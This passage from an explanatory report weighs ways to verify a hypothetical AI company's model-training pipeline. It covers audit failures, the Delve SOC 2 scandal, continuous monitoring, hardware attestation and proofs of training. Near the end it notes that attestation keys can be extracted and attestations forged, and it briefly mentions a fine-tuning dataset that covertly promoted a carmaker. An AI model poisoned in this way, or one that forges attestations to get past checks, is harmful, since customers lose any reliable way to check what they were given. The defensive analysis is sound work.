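Critics say these audits reward paperwork, and some evidence supports them. In 2019, Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao built an online shop with 35 payment-security flaws they could switch on and off, then had six approved scanning services scan it. None of the six fully followed the payment-card industry's guidelines, and they certified shops with major flaws. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The study tested automated website scans, which are less thorough than a full audit, so the failure rate doesn't apply to an audit like P's.

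The most prominent recent case concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused it in *Delve* of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real testing. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports found conclusions filled in before the audit, and that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of reports. Captain Compliance also sells compliance software, so its account calls for some caution.

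Delve disputes the accusations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributes the similarities between reports to standard templates, and several of its customers have moved to competitors. Templates could explain identical descriptions of common controls, but not test results written before anyone ran the tests, if that is what the leaked drafts contain.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal risk. P takes the same risk when it relies on its cloud company's report, and so do P's customers when they rely on P's report.

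Accountants had complained about the market before the case became public. In February, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described firms that feared for the credibility of SOC reports as vendors promised faster and cheaper ones. The AICPA is responding through peer review, in which accounting firms inspect each other's work. Its *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that, from June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early when a firm with SOC 2 clients was due for inspection. This seems sensible, but it is too early to know whether it works.

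A deeper problem is that the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with security audits, but P could still copy one part of the design by paying a second firm to repeat a few of the auditor's tests.

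There is less evidence in favour of certification. HITRUST cites its certified customers' record of reported breaches over two years. But HITRUST sells the certificates, some breaches go unnoticed or unreported, and companies that seek a demanding certificate may have been more careful to begin with.

Audits also lag behind the systems they cover. If P merges 1,500 changes to its pipeline code a year, the pipeline will have changed more than 1,000 times by the time a customer reads the October report the following June. If the auditor had finished testing in January, the storage problem would have begun a month after the tests ended and could have lasted until the next audit.

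### Continuous checks, machine-readable evidence and proofs

Continuous monitoring is the easiest way to fix this lag. A short program could compare the permissions of every new job with P's procedure and alert somebody if they differed, which would have exposed the storage problem on the first day. But monitoring only catches failures that somebody thought to check for, and nobody would have written a program to check whether the security policy covered fine-tuning.

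The results are useful outside P only if other companies' software can read them. NIST publishes a standard format, OSCAL, for controls, test plans and results. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US government agencies, began a pilot called 20x in 2025 that relies on automated checks and machine-readable evidence instead of long written descriptions. FedRAMP approved the first services under 20x that year. A common format makes evidence faster to compare but doesn't make it more accurate, so the data should come straight from the system that produced it, signed and timestamped.

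Some processors support hardware attestation, which means they can run a program in a protected mode and sign a statement of which software they loaded. P's customers could use that statement to check for themselves that a job started from the approved container image.

The slowdown from protected mode depends heavily on the work. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that it slowed typical language model requests on NVIDIA's H100 processor by less than 7 percent. Jonghyun Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models across four protected processors, which had to encrypt everything they sent each other. Each training step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. Newer processors can encrypt these connections in hardware, so the slowdown should now be smaller, and training an adapter on one processor avoids most of it.

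Hardware attestation can also be attacked. In October 2025, TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, which allowed attestations to be forged. The attack requires physical access, so P would still depend on its cloud company's physical security. An attestation of P's approved image would also have been correct on 14 July, even though the start-up script then downloaded two more packages.

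A cryptographic proof of training lets a customer verify that a particular dataset and training method produced a model, without P revealing the weights. It needs no trusted hardware. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built such a system and tested it on an image model with 10 million weights. Anyone could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 images. At that speed, three passes over the software company's 19,874 examples in batches of 16 would take 3,727 steps, or about 39 days of proving. Model A, with 8 billion weights, is also 800 times the size of the tested model.

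For now, P would do better to spend its money on the permission check and a second firm's retests. Even an affordable proof would not have exposed the dataset that secretly promoted a carmaker, because P did train the adapter on the file its customer had approved.
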